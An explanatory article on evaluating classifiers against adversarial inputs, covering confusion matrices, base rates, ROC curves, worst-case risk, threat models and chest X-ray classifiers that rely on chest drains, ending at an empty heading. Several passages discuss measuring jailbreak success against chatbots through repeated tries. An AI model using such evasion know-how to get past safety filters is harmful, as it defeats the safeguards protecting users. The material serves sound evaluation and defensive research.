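# Evaluating how classifiers fail when inputs are chosen to fool them

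## What a confusion matrix shows and what an attacker changes

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Examples include spam filters, virus scanners, and programs that check chest X-rays for pneumonia or compare a face with a passport photograph. To find out how well a classifier works, developers run it on a test set, a collection of inputs that people have already labeled with their true classes. They usually summarize the results in a confusion matrix, a table that counts the test inputs by true class and predicted class.

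A confusion matrix describes average behaviour on inputs gathered beforehand. But many classifiers face people who want them to fail, such as spammers, virus writers, and people who hold someone else's photograph up to a camera. An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen or altered to make the classifier err. The study of these inputs is now a large field. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 references on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

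### A score, a threshold and four cells

Most classifiers compute a numerical score that rises as the input looks more like the class of interest, and they flag the input if the score is above a threshold that someone has to choose. With a lower threshold, the classifier catches more harmful inputs but also flags more harmless ones.

Suppose a filter screens 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. At its threshold, it catches 99% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. The class a classifier is meant to detect, here the harmful messages, is by convention called "positive". Each message falls into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix.

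| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 990 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,995 false positives (FP) | 994,005 true negatives (TN) | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,985 | 994,015 | 1,000,000 |

A false positive is a harmless message that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful message that it misses. All the common summary figures are calculated from the counts of these two errors and the two kinds of correct result.

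| Measure | Formula | This filter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 99.5% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 99% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.5% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 16.5% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.28 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | (TP×TN − FP×FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)] | 0.40 |

Accuracy is the share of all messages that the filter sorted correctly, and it is nearly useless for rare harms. A filter that passes everything would get 999,000 of the million right, and its 99.9% accuracy would be higher than the real filter's. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) uses this kind of classifier to show how accuracy overstates the performance of any program that is biased towards the larger class.

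Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. Someone worried about what gets through would look at recall, which is 99%. Precision matters to the moderator who reviews the flagged messages, because about five in every six are harmless.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays near the smaller of the two, which is why it is only 0.28 here. Chicco and Jurman point out that F1 leaves out true negatives and depends on which class counts as positive. If the harmless messages are the positive class, the same four cells give an F1 of 0.997. The Matthews coefficient uses all four cells and stays at 0.40 when the classes are swapped. It is the ordinary correlation between true and predicted labels, with each label written as 0 or 1, and it runs from −1 for a classifier that is always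 wrong, through 0 for coin tossing, to +1 for one that is always right.

Chicco and Jurman recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient over both accuracy and F1, and it is probably the best of the three as a single number. But because it treats the two classes symmetrically, it cannot reflect an operator's view of how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. For a filter, reporting recall and precision separately is more useful than combining them into any single score.

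### Why most of the flags are wrong

The low precision surprises people, since neither 99% nor 0.5% sounds bad. The cause is the base rate, the share of inputs that are truly positive. If that share is b, the recall R and the false positive rate F, then

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F).

When b is one in a thousand, harmless messages outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, so the 0.5% of harmless messages that the filter flags far outnumber the 99% of harmful messages that it catches. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, a typical laboratory mix, the same filter catches 990 harmful messages and raises 5 false alarms, for a precision of 99.5%. A precision figure from a balanced test set therefore doesn't apply to a stream in which harm is rare unless it is recomputed for the real base rate.

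Axelsson described this problem in computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The paper's example is a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each touching about ten records. Even if the detector catches every break-in, its false positive rate must be about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in a thousand, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson wrote that nobody would care about the alarms by then.

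Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system far more than the detection rate does, and the same is true of the message filter. Perfect recall would raise its precision only from 16.5% to 16.7%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 28%. For half the flags to be correct, the filter would need a false positive rate of about one in a thousand, a fifth of its current rate.

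Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still raised false alarms on about one in a hundred harmless events.

### What the ROC curve adds

All the figures so far depend on a single threshold, which often hasn't been chosen when the classifier is evaluated. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) give the example of a medical screening test meant for several clinics, each of which may need its own threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly picked harmful message gets a higher score than a randomly picked harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing.

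The message filter's ROC curve passes through the point where the false positive rate is 0.5% and recall is 99%. Since the curve never falls, the area under it is at least 0.995 × 0.99, or 0.985. That looks excellent even though most of the filter's flags are wrong, because the ROC curve does not depend on the base rate.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, show the same effect at a milder ratio of 1 to 100. A detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a ROC curve that looks excellent, yet it produces about 100 false alarms for every 99 hits. For rare events, they recommend plotting precision against recall instead. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, go further and argue that the area under the curve should no longer be the standard measure. That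 seems too strong for cases where the threshold is still undecided, because the area shows how well the scores separate the classes. But it should not be the basis for deciding to switch a filter on.

### More than two classes

With more classes the table grows, and the entry in row i and column j is the number of inputs of true class i that the classifier put in class j. Correct answers lie on the diagonal. Every other entry counts a particular kind of mistake, which is where the name "confusion matrix" comes from. Suppose one team of moderators handles fraud and another handles threats of violence, so the filter also has to name the kind of harm. It might then classify the million messages as follows.

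| True class | Labelled fraud | Labelled threat | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud (600) | 590 | 6 | 4 |
| Threat (400) | 150 | 244 | 6 |
| Harmless (999,000) | 4,000 | 995 | 994,005 |

The filter still stops 990 harmful messages and misses 10. But it sends 150 of the 400 threats to the fraud team, while sending only 6 fraud messages to the threat team. Accuracy falls only from 99.50% to 99.48%, but the misrouted threats are easy to see in the second row of the matrix.

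To read a confusion matrix correctly, however, a reader has to know whether the true classes are in the rows or the columns. Writers differ on this, and the two are easy to mix up. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (Beddar-Wiesing, Moallemy-Oureh and colleagues, 2025) puts true classes in the rows but describes precision as the top left cell divided by the sum of the first row, which is recall in that layout. The paper's formulas are correct.

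### Ten misses, scattered or alike

The 10 in the two-class table is the number of missed messages, and the table records nothing else about them.

Suppose the ten have nothing in common, and each got through by some accident of wording. An attacker who writes a new harmful message then has about a 1% chance of getting it past the filter. If the tries are independent, the chance that all n fail is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That reaches 50% after 69 tries and 95% after about 300. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) applied this formula to records of repeated attempts to jailbreak chatbots (make them comply with requests they should refuse). The results followed the predicted curve on each of 159 requests.

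A deterministic filter gives the same message the same score every time, so the attacker has to vary the message enough to make each try independent.

Suppose instead that all ten missed messages are pictures of text, that the filter reads only typed words, and that no other harmful message in the test set was a picture. Recall is then 990 out of 990 on typed messages and 0 out of 10 on pictures. An attacker who puts the text in a picture gets through every time, yet the confusion matrix is the same as before. Pictures of text are a blind spot for this filter, meaning a group of inputs that share a describable property and on which the classifier errs far more often than it does on average.

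The arithmetic behind this is short. Divide the harmful inputs into types, let w be the share that belongs to a given type and r the recall on that type. Overall recall is then a weighted mean:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ.

For the filter with the picture problem, overall recall is 0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 0%, or 99%. Whoever collected the test set determined those weights, but an attacker can choose others. An informed attacker would sensibly send only the type with the lowest recall, so the filter's recall against that attacker is the minimum of the r's, which here is zero. More generally, a type that makes up 1% of the test set can lower overall recall by at most one percentage point, however poorly the filter detects it.

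The minimum depends on how finely we divide the types. If every message counts as its own type, a single miss makes the minimum zero and the figure useless. A type has to be something an attacker could recognise and reproduce, and the test set has to hold enough examples of it to measure. Ten pictures is a small sample.

An experiment by Arp and colleagues shows how far recall can move with the mix of inputs. They trained a published detector of malicious Android apps twice, each time with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store. The 1,000 malicious apps came from Chinese app markets in one run and from Google's store in the other. Recall was 96.4% in the first run and 84.6% in the second, while accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The web address of Google's store was among the five features that counted most towards "harmless", so the detector had partly learned to tell where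 an app came from. Because they retrained the detector for each run, this is not quite one classifier measured on two types of input, but testing only with the malware from Chinese markets would have given no hint of the problem.

### When a lower threshold does not help

Lowering the threshold is the obvious fix for a type with low recall, but whether it works depends on how the missed messages score. If the ten pictures all score just under the threshold, lowering it slightly catches them and adds a few false alarms.

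But if the filter can't extract any information from a picture, nothing would make it score a harmful picture higher than a harmless message. If the two kinds of score have the same distribution, the filter flags the same share of harmful pictures as of harmless messages at every threshold. At the current threshold that share is 0.5%, so the filter would most likely catch none of the ten harmful pictures. To catch five of them, the operator would have to accept a false positive rate of 50%, or 499,500 false alarms. The ROC curve for harmful pictures is the diagonal line of random guessing, with an area of 0.5 under it.

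The overall area does not reveal this failure, because it too is a weighted mean over types. With 99% of the weight on typed messages, it can be as high as 0.995. Changing the threshold cannot fix the problem, because the scores do not separate the two classes. The operator needs a filter that can read pictures, or some other control, such as holding back pictures from unknown senders.

### Average risk and worst-case risk

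Types are one way to describe an attacker's freedom. A more general way starts from the single input and asks what the attacker may do to it. Write f for the classifier, x for an input, y for its true class, and L for the loss, which in the simplest case is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The average risk is the expected loss over the stream of inputs:

average risk = E[ L(f(x), y) ].

With this loss it is just the error rate, 5,005 in a million for the message filter. For the worst case, let A(x) be the set of allowed changes, meaning all the versions of x that the attacker could submit and that still belong to class y. Then

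worst-case risk = E[ max over x′ in A(x) of L(f(x′), y) ].

When an attacker can change inputs, an input counts as an error if any allowed version of it fools the classifier. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give this definition in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* for changes within a fixed distance of the original. They note that distance is not always the right limit. For malware, the requirement is that the altered program still does its damage.

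The two risks can differ widely. Suppose an attacker can rewrite each of the 1,000 harmful messages in 50 ways, and the filter catches 99% of the resulting 50,000 versions. If the misses are independent, about 39.5% of the messages (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) have at least one version that gets through. Average recall is then 99%, but worst-case recall is about 60%. If the 500 misses are instead all 50 versions of the same ten messages, worst-case recall is still 99%.

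This differs from the pictures, where misses of one kind were the bad case, because the attacker can choose different things in the two cases. An attacker who has to get one particular message through does better when the misses are spread thinly over all kinds of message. One who will accept any harmful message, or can turn any message into a kind the classifier often misses, does better when the misses are concentrated in that kind.

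Real data are uneven in this way. Schaeffer and colleagues found that for most of the chatbots, the average success rate across all jailbreak requests rose much more slowly with the number of tries than the success rate on any single request did. This was because a small share of requests had a tiny chance of success on each try. Putting the average single-try rate into the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ would have overstated the success rate after many tries.

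The two risks also require different methods of measurement. Carlini and colleagues observe that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate the average. Random sampling is very unlikely to find the worst case. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it directly. Evaluators usually can't compute the maximum exactly, so they run the best search they can, which for image classifiers often means following the classifier's gradients.

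A search of that kind gives only a lower bound on the worst-case risk, because the failures it finds are real but it may miss others. If it finds none, the classifier may be sound or the search may have been too weak.

### What a threat model has to state

A threat model specifies the set A(x) and the other assumptions about the attacker: what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and how many tries are allowed. As Carlini and colleagues put it, without a threat model a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. An attacker with no limits, for example, could change the program's code instead of its inputs.

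Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three goals an attacker may have: making the system produce wrong outputs, making it unavailable to others, and extracting private information from it. Evasion, which means altering the inputs to a finished classifier, serves the first goal. Attackers also differ in how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker can at most send queries and see the answers, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. Vassilev and colleagues also list the training data, the model, its source code and the inputs at test time among the things an attacker may control. Corrupting the training data is a serious problem too, but it requires different tests from those that search for bad inputs.

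A usable threat model for the message filter might assume an attacker who wants to deliver a fraudulent message. The attacker can change the wording and format, but the link must work and the reader must still understand what to do. The attacker knows roughly how such filters work, has no copy of this one, and learns only whether each message arrived. The service closes an account after ten blocked messages, and the attacker has one account.

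Each clause affects the attacker's chance of success. If misses are scattered and each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with ten tries has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once. If new accounts are free and the attacker opens thirty, that makes 300 tries and the chance rises to 95%. The weak point is then the sign-up page, and work on the classifier may not be the best use of the operator's money.

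Defenders most often err in their own favour by assuming that the attacker knows too little. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. Instead of relying on attackers not learning how the filter works, a defence may rely on a small secret, such as fresh random numbers, if the secret is easy to replace and cannot be worked out from the system's answers.

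A test should therefore use adaptive attacks, designed for the particular classifier or defence under test. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with off-the-shelf attacks to be of very limited use, because those attacks were tuned against other defences. Plenty of published work falls short of this demanding standard. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and judged the threat model at least partly inappropriate in more than half.

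### Attack success rate, in two directions

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the classifier makes the error the attacker wants. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which succeed if the predicted class is anything other than the true one, from targeted attacks, which succeed only if it is the class the attacker wanted. In the three-class table above, a fraud message that the filter labels as a threat counts as an untargeted success, even though the filter still stops it from reaching its victim.

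For a filter with two outcomes it is clearest to keep two separate rates:

- forced misses: of the harmful inputs attacked, the share that the filter passes while they are still harmful;
- forced false alarms: of the harmless inputs attacked, the share that the filter flags while they are still harmless.

Most people think of attacks that force misses. Carlini and colleagues remark that in malware detection, forcing false alarms may be of no interest. In other settings, an attacker might want to get a rival's messages blocked, or to overwhelm moderators with false alarms so that they stop looking. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should tackle an electronic alarm during working hours, when the staff are used to it going off for nothing.

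Combining the two directions of error into one figure can hide an attack. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after an attack within stated limits, is a sensible measure when the classes are about equal in size and every input is under attack. It would be a poor choice for the message filter. If attackers got all 1,000 harmful messages through and left the harmless ones alone, recall would be zero, but accuracy would only fall from 99.5% to 99.4%.

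Even within one direction, a success rate depends on several choices that reports do not always state, such as what to divide by. If an attacker reworks the 990 messages that the filter had caught and gets 495 of them through, the rate is 50%. If the ten messages that the filter had already missed also count as successful attacks, the rate is 505 out of 1,000, or 50.5%. The difference is trivial here but can be large for a weaker system. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a set of 160 supposedly harmful chatbot requests, of which between 31% and 52% succeeded without an attack, depending on the chatbot. Some of those requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, were not harmful.

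Another choice is how many tries an attack gets at each request. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one jailbreaking method had a success rate of 89% and its rival 31%. The first method had 392 responses to pick from for each request, and the second had one. A request with a 1% chance of success per response succeeds at least once in 392 responses 98% of the time, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better. They also put the same plain requests to one chatbot 50 times each, without any jailbreaking method, at a setting that makes its answers more random. This succeeded on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 purpose-built methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same chatbot, though with a different judge of success.

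When evaluators test a classifier against several attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend counting the inputs on which at least one attack worked. If one attack fools the classifier on 30 of 100 messages and another fools it on a different 30, each has a success rate of 30%, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on 60%.

For these reasons, *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey of robots and other machines that act in the world, argues that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and should not be compared directly across different ones. Chouldechova and colleagues add that a shared threat model is not enough, because judges make mistakes about which attacks succeeded. Suppose a is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and u is the share of failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate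 is then ta + u(1 − a).

Suppose two systems each fail half the time under attack, and a judge is right in 80% of cases on each. If the judge's errors on the first system are mostly failed attacks counted as successes (t = 90%, u = 30%), that system will seem to fail 60% of the time. If its errors on the second are mostly successful attacks it missed (t = 76%, u = 16%), that system will seem to fail 46% of the time, and so look safer than the first even though both fail equally often.

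For the message filter, the judge is whoever checks whether a reworked message would still do harm. If reworking had broken the link in 100 of the 495 messages that got through, the true rate of forced misses would be 395 out of 990, or about 40%.

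## Chest X-ray classifiers that relied on signs of treatment

A classifier can have a dangerous weakness even when nobody is trying to fool it. One of the clearest cases involves pneumothorax, in which air collects in the space around a lung and makes breathing harder. According to the survey *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*, some forms get steadily worse and, if untreated, cause the heart and lungs to fail. Doctors sometimes only monitor a pneumothorax, but they commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out and is visible on an X-ray.

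### Missed cases without a drain

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions that a program had extracted from radiologists' reports. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a classifier trained on this collection. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. The labels did not mention drains, so a radiologist recorded which pneumothorax cases in the test set had one. The classifier was much better at detecting pneumothorax in patients who had already been treated with a drain.

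| Pneumothorax cases | Share of cases | Area under the ROC curve | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 80% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 20% | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| All | 100% | 0.87 | not given |

The subgroup figures do not quite match the overall area. If each comparison had used the same X-rays without pneumothorax, the overall area would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. Perhaps the comparison images differed between the subgroups. The gap between the subgroups is still well supported, because a second team found it in other data. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues trained new classifiers on CheXpert, another public collection, and two data science students labeled the drains. The area was 0.85 when all 300 pneumothorax patients in the test had drains and 0.77 when none did. On the NIH images, the same classifiers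 scored 0.81 and 0.66.

Patients without drains need the classifier most, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a patient with a drain already has a diagnosis and is usually out of danger. One proposed use of these classifiers is to move urgent X-rays to the front of the queue. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) found that X-rays showing a pneumothorax at a Munich hospital went unreported for an average of an hour and a half, although an experienced radiologist needs only a minute or two to read one. A classifier that responds to drains would tend to move up patients whose doctors already know about the pneumothorax.

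The confusion matrix could not show this problem because it counts treated and untreated patients in the same row, just as the message filter's table combined typed messages and pictures. A separate row for untreated patients would reveal the problem, but someone would first have to label which X-rays show drains.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, and drains are only one cause. They also examined a hip fracture detector with an area under the curve of 0.994. Its recall was 98.1% overall but 90.0% on subtle fractures, of which the test set had only 38. Classifiers may do badly on a subgroup because it is rare, its visual signs are faint, or its labels are often wrong.

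### Tests in which the drain points the wrong way

A shortcut feature is correlated with a class in the training data but is not part of what defines it. One way to measure how heavily a classifier relies on a shortcut is to test it on images where the shortcut is misleading.

Rueckel and colleagues also recorded tubes in patients without pneumothorax (293 out of 2,302), which let them compare patients who had pneumothorax but no tube with patients who had a tube but no pneumothorax. Classifiers trained on public data could lose all ability to tell these two groups apart. The team, which included researchers from the equipment maker Siemens Healthineers, then tried to make the classifier learn the disease itself by outlining the pneumothorax in the training images. With outlines for about half of the positive images, the area under the curve was 0.60 for patients without tubes and 0.77 for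 those with them. A later version had outlines for all the positive images and scored 0.83 and 0.89. The outlines may not account for all of this large improvement, because the later version also learned from new images, a few of them from the test hospital.

In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) built a training set from CheXpert in which 75% of the pneumothorax patients had chest drains and 75% of the other patients did not. A standard classifier had an area under the ROC curve of 0.995 on test images where the presence or absence of a drain matched the diagnosis. On images where it didn't match, the area was 0.23, far below the 0.5 of random guessing. The classifier usually gave a patient with a drain but no pneumothorax a higher score than a patient with a pneumothorax but no drain.

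The classifier had still learned something about lungs. In that training set, the presence of a drain triples the odds of pneumothorax (0.75 / 0.25) and its absence cuts them to a third. Kina and Petersen removed this effect by rescaling the scores separately for images with and without drains, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. The area was then 0.73 on both kinds of test image. These figures are rough because the test set had only 100 images. The correction also works only for shortcuts that someone has already found, since the system must know whether each new X-ray shows a drain.

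### How programs search for blind spots

The 2019 audit depended on a radiologist noticing the drains. Researchers have since tried to automate the search under the name of slice discovery, a slice being a group of inputs that share some property. A full search has five steps:

1. Turn each test image into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar vectors. The numbers usually come from an inner layer of a neural network.
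2. Group the images by the similarity of their vectors, and often by the classifier's errors as well.
3. Rank the groups, for instance by error rate.
4. Describe in words what the images in a high-ranking group have in common.
5. Collect fresh images that fit the description and check whether the classifier really does worse on them.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version of the first three steps, using the classifier's inner layer and k-means, a standard grouping method. Among the pneumothorax cases, drains appeared in 17% of the group with the most errors and 84% of the group with the fewest. The same procedure failed to separate the known subgroups in a set of bone X-rays.

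Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a more elaborate method that later work still builds on. It takes its vectors from models trained on images paired with text, so that a picture and a phrase that fits it have similar vectors. Domino then assumes that every image comes from one of several hidden groups, and it chooses the groups to maximize

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · [ P(yᵢ | j) · P(ŷᵢ | j) ]^γ.

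Here j runs over the groups, zᵢ is the vector of image i, yᵢ is its true class and ŷᵢ is its predicted class. Within each group, the vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution. γ controls how much the classifier's errors affect the grouping. If γ is zero, the grouping depends only on how the images look. As γ grows, each group tends to contain images from a single cell of the confusion matrix, such as the missed pneumothoraces.

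Domino names a group by averaging the vectors of the group's images and subtracting the average vector for the group's most common class. The difference roughly represents what sets these images apart from others of their class. Domino compares this difference with the vectors of thousands of phrases and returns the best match.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they knew which slice of the data the classifier did badly on. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, and earlier methods found it in at most 23%. On everyday photographs, the first phrase Domino gave to describe the slice was its name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the cause of the errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like this can give developers a false sense of security.

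For shortcuts in photographs, a crude baseline that only sorted the images into the cells of the confusion matrix beat Domino's grouping. This makes some sense, because if a classifier relies heavily on drains, most of the pneumothoraces it misses will be ones without drains. Looking at the missed images might therefore reveal the blind spot, although counting them does not.

### Newer methods and what their benchmarks leave out

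Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *CB-SLICE* that Domino's descriptions may have little to do with why the classifier failed, because they come from a separate model. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first predict a list of named properties and then predict the class from those properties alone. CB-SLICE finds the properties that most affect the prediction when someone overrides them, and groups the misclassified images by their scores on those properties. It names each group after the properties that most determine membership. To save the auditor time, it ranks the groups by how compact they are and how consistently the classifier gives the same wrong answer, with a penalty for very small groups.

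The usual measure of success is precision at 10, the share of a group's ten most typical images that belong to the blind spot the researchers already knew about. The figures below are for one of two ways of training the bottleneck model.

| Benchmark | Known blind spots | CB-SLICE | Domino | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Birds on the wrong background | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| CelebA | Blond men; women in heavy makeup | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
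| MetaShift | Cats outdoors; dogs indoors | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| MNIST-Sum | Digit pairs without their usual color; a rare pair | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

CB-SLICE had an advantage here because its list of properties already included the cause of the failure. In the digit benchmark, for example, Konforti and colleagues colored most of the (1,1) pairs red and added "red" to the list. Someone auditing a pneumothorax classifier in 2019 would have needed "chest drain" on the list, but nobody had put it there. The researchers acknowledge that the method depends on a complete and accurate list, but it also found a failure they had not planted, in which the classifier misread a right-hand 3 as a 2.

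*A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) adapted Domino to use the radiologist's report and the technical data stored with each chest X-ray, and tested it on classifiers with deliberate flaws. One was a pneumothorax classifier whose training data linked tubes and other devices to the absence of disease, the reverse of the usual pattern. Precision at 10 was 0.57 with images alone and 0.64 with images and technical data, compared with 0.47 for a baseline that did no grouping. The words that stood out in the failing group's reports included "tube" and "line", which would have helped an auditor find the flaw. Results were weaker when the flaw was wrong labels, and using images alone then did no better than the baseline.

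All three evaluations score a method on whichever of its groups best matches the known answer. A real audit has no known answer, so someone has to decide which groups show real failures. No search can find a failure that is absent from the test data, a limit that *GH-ESD* (2025), another slice discovery method, also acknowledges. None of the methods described here would have found the drain problem using a test set without untreated patients.

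### Drains and the gap between men and women

Slice discovery has helped to explain why several studies found that chest X-ray classifiers performed differently on men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. Earlier researchers had ruled out breast shadows, an obvious anatomical explanation.

In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) grouped the images and ranked the groups by Brier score, the mean squared difference between the classifier's score and the true label of 0 or 1. The best and worst groups differed in how many patients had drains. Both men and women with drains tended to get higher scores than those without, whether or not they had a pneumothorax. Among CheXpert patients without pneumothorax, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain, so a classifier that relies on drains should raise more false alarms among men.

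Olesen and colleagues then compared classifier performance on men and women using two versions of the CheXpert test set. With drains as they naturally occurred, the areas under the curve for men and women differed significantly (p < 0.001). When they made drains equally common in both sexes, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). This does not prove that the gap had vanished, and they note that differences in other illnesses could also contribute. Still, their conclusion that drains explain a large part of the gap seems fair.

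The same search suggested a new shortcut in detecting atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. Olesen and colleagues checked 100 images from each of the best and worst groups for heart monitor cables. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the images that the classifier handled worst and 10% of those it handled best. Among patients with the disease, the figures were 50% and 99%. This looks like another case of a classifier treating hospital equipment as a sign of disease, although Olesen and colleagues did not repeat the balancing test for the cables.

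### Chance finds and how to screen them out

An auditor who searches many groups of images will find some with high error rates even if the classifier has no blind spot. If the classifier errs on 10% of images of every kind and the auditor looks at 100 separate groups of 20 images, about four groups will have an error rate of 25% or more by chance. Slice discovery makes the problem worse when it uses the classifier's errors to form the groups.

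The basic protection is held-out confirmation, in which the auditor searches one part of the test data, writes down the suspected pattern, and measures it again on a part not used in the search. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) gives an example from a language model answering questions about documents. During the search, one of 34 candidate properties was associated with a 36-percentage-point difference in error rate. On held-out questions, the difference was 5 points.

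Repantis and colleagues also propose a way to decide which patterns deserve that second look. Their procedure, JANUS, starts from a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. It makes decoys by shuffling the yes and no labels at random among the examples, so that any link between a decoy and the errors is due to chance. If R of the L real properties and D of the K decoys show a difference above some threshold, the estimated share of false finds is

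(L / K) · D / R.

For instance, if 4 of 40 properties and 2 of 200 decoys pass a threshold, the estimate is 10%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps the estimate at or below 10%. It then reports a property only if the held-out data show a difference of at least 10 points in the same direction.

The decoys do not seem to add much. A standard test that shuffles the errors, with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for testing many candidates, confirmed the same six patterns as JANUS in an experiment with a built-in difficulty. Neither method confirmed any patterns in two public benchmarks. In simulations without any real pattern, JANUS reported at least one pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of audits, compared with about 1.5% for the standard method. The held-out check was more useful, since it cut the false reports of both methods by more than half.

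Strict screening also misses real problems. With the 115 to 160 examples in these audits, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points for JANUS to confirm it in about 80% of simulations. An audit of this size that confirms nothing is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has no blind spots.

Auditors can reduce the number of chance finds by choosing a few subgroups in advance for medical reasons. The maker of a commercial chest X-ray system did this in *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (Tang, Seah and colleagues, 2023), which tested how well the system judged the position of different types of tube. For each type, the study counted only patients who had that tube, because the many X-rays without one are easy and inflate the overall figure. The area under the curve ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 and was lowest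 for thin lines inserted through the arm. The researchers noticed afterwards that all ten badly placed breathing tubes the system failed to flag were in patients who also had a second device in the gullet or stomach. That pattern needs a new test, especially because there is no count of how many patients with correctly judged tubes also had such a device.

### Whether people can name what a group has in common

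With most slice discovery methods, a person has to work out what the images in a group share. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) showed 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft two sets of failures each. All 14 could describe the visual features behind at least one set, and ten could describe them for both. The researchers did not check whether the descriptions were right.

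*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people's descriptions of a classifier's errors were correct. The researchers showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 everyday photographs in which a classifier had often failed to detect an object such as a giraffe or a train. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of errors. The students wrote 180 descriptions, and the researchers found enough matching photographs to test 136 of them. A description counted as correct if the classifier's accuracy on matching photographs was at least 20 points below its accuracy on photographs of that object in general.

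By this standard, 73% of the descriptions of Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot's groups and 35% for the random errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random errors was statistically significant. For 75% of the groups from the two methods, at least one of the three students who saw the group described it differently from the others.

Descriptions that fitted most of the photographs in a group were no more likely to be correct. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, against 61% for the two methods overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods pick out the failures within a larger group that the classifier mostly handles well. For example, 20 missed giraffes behind fences might look like a blind spot even if the classifier recognizes most giraffes behind fences. Radiologists looking at X-rays might do better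 or worse than students looking at photographs, but in either case the fifth step of the search is the most important one for an auditor to carry out.

### What an attacker could do with a blind spot

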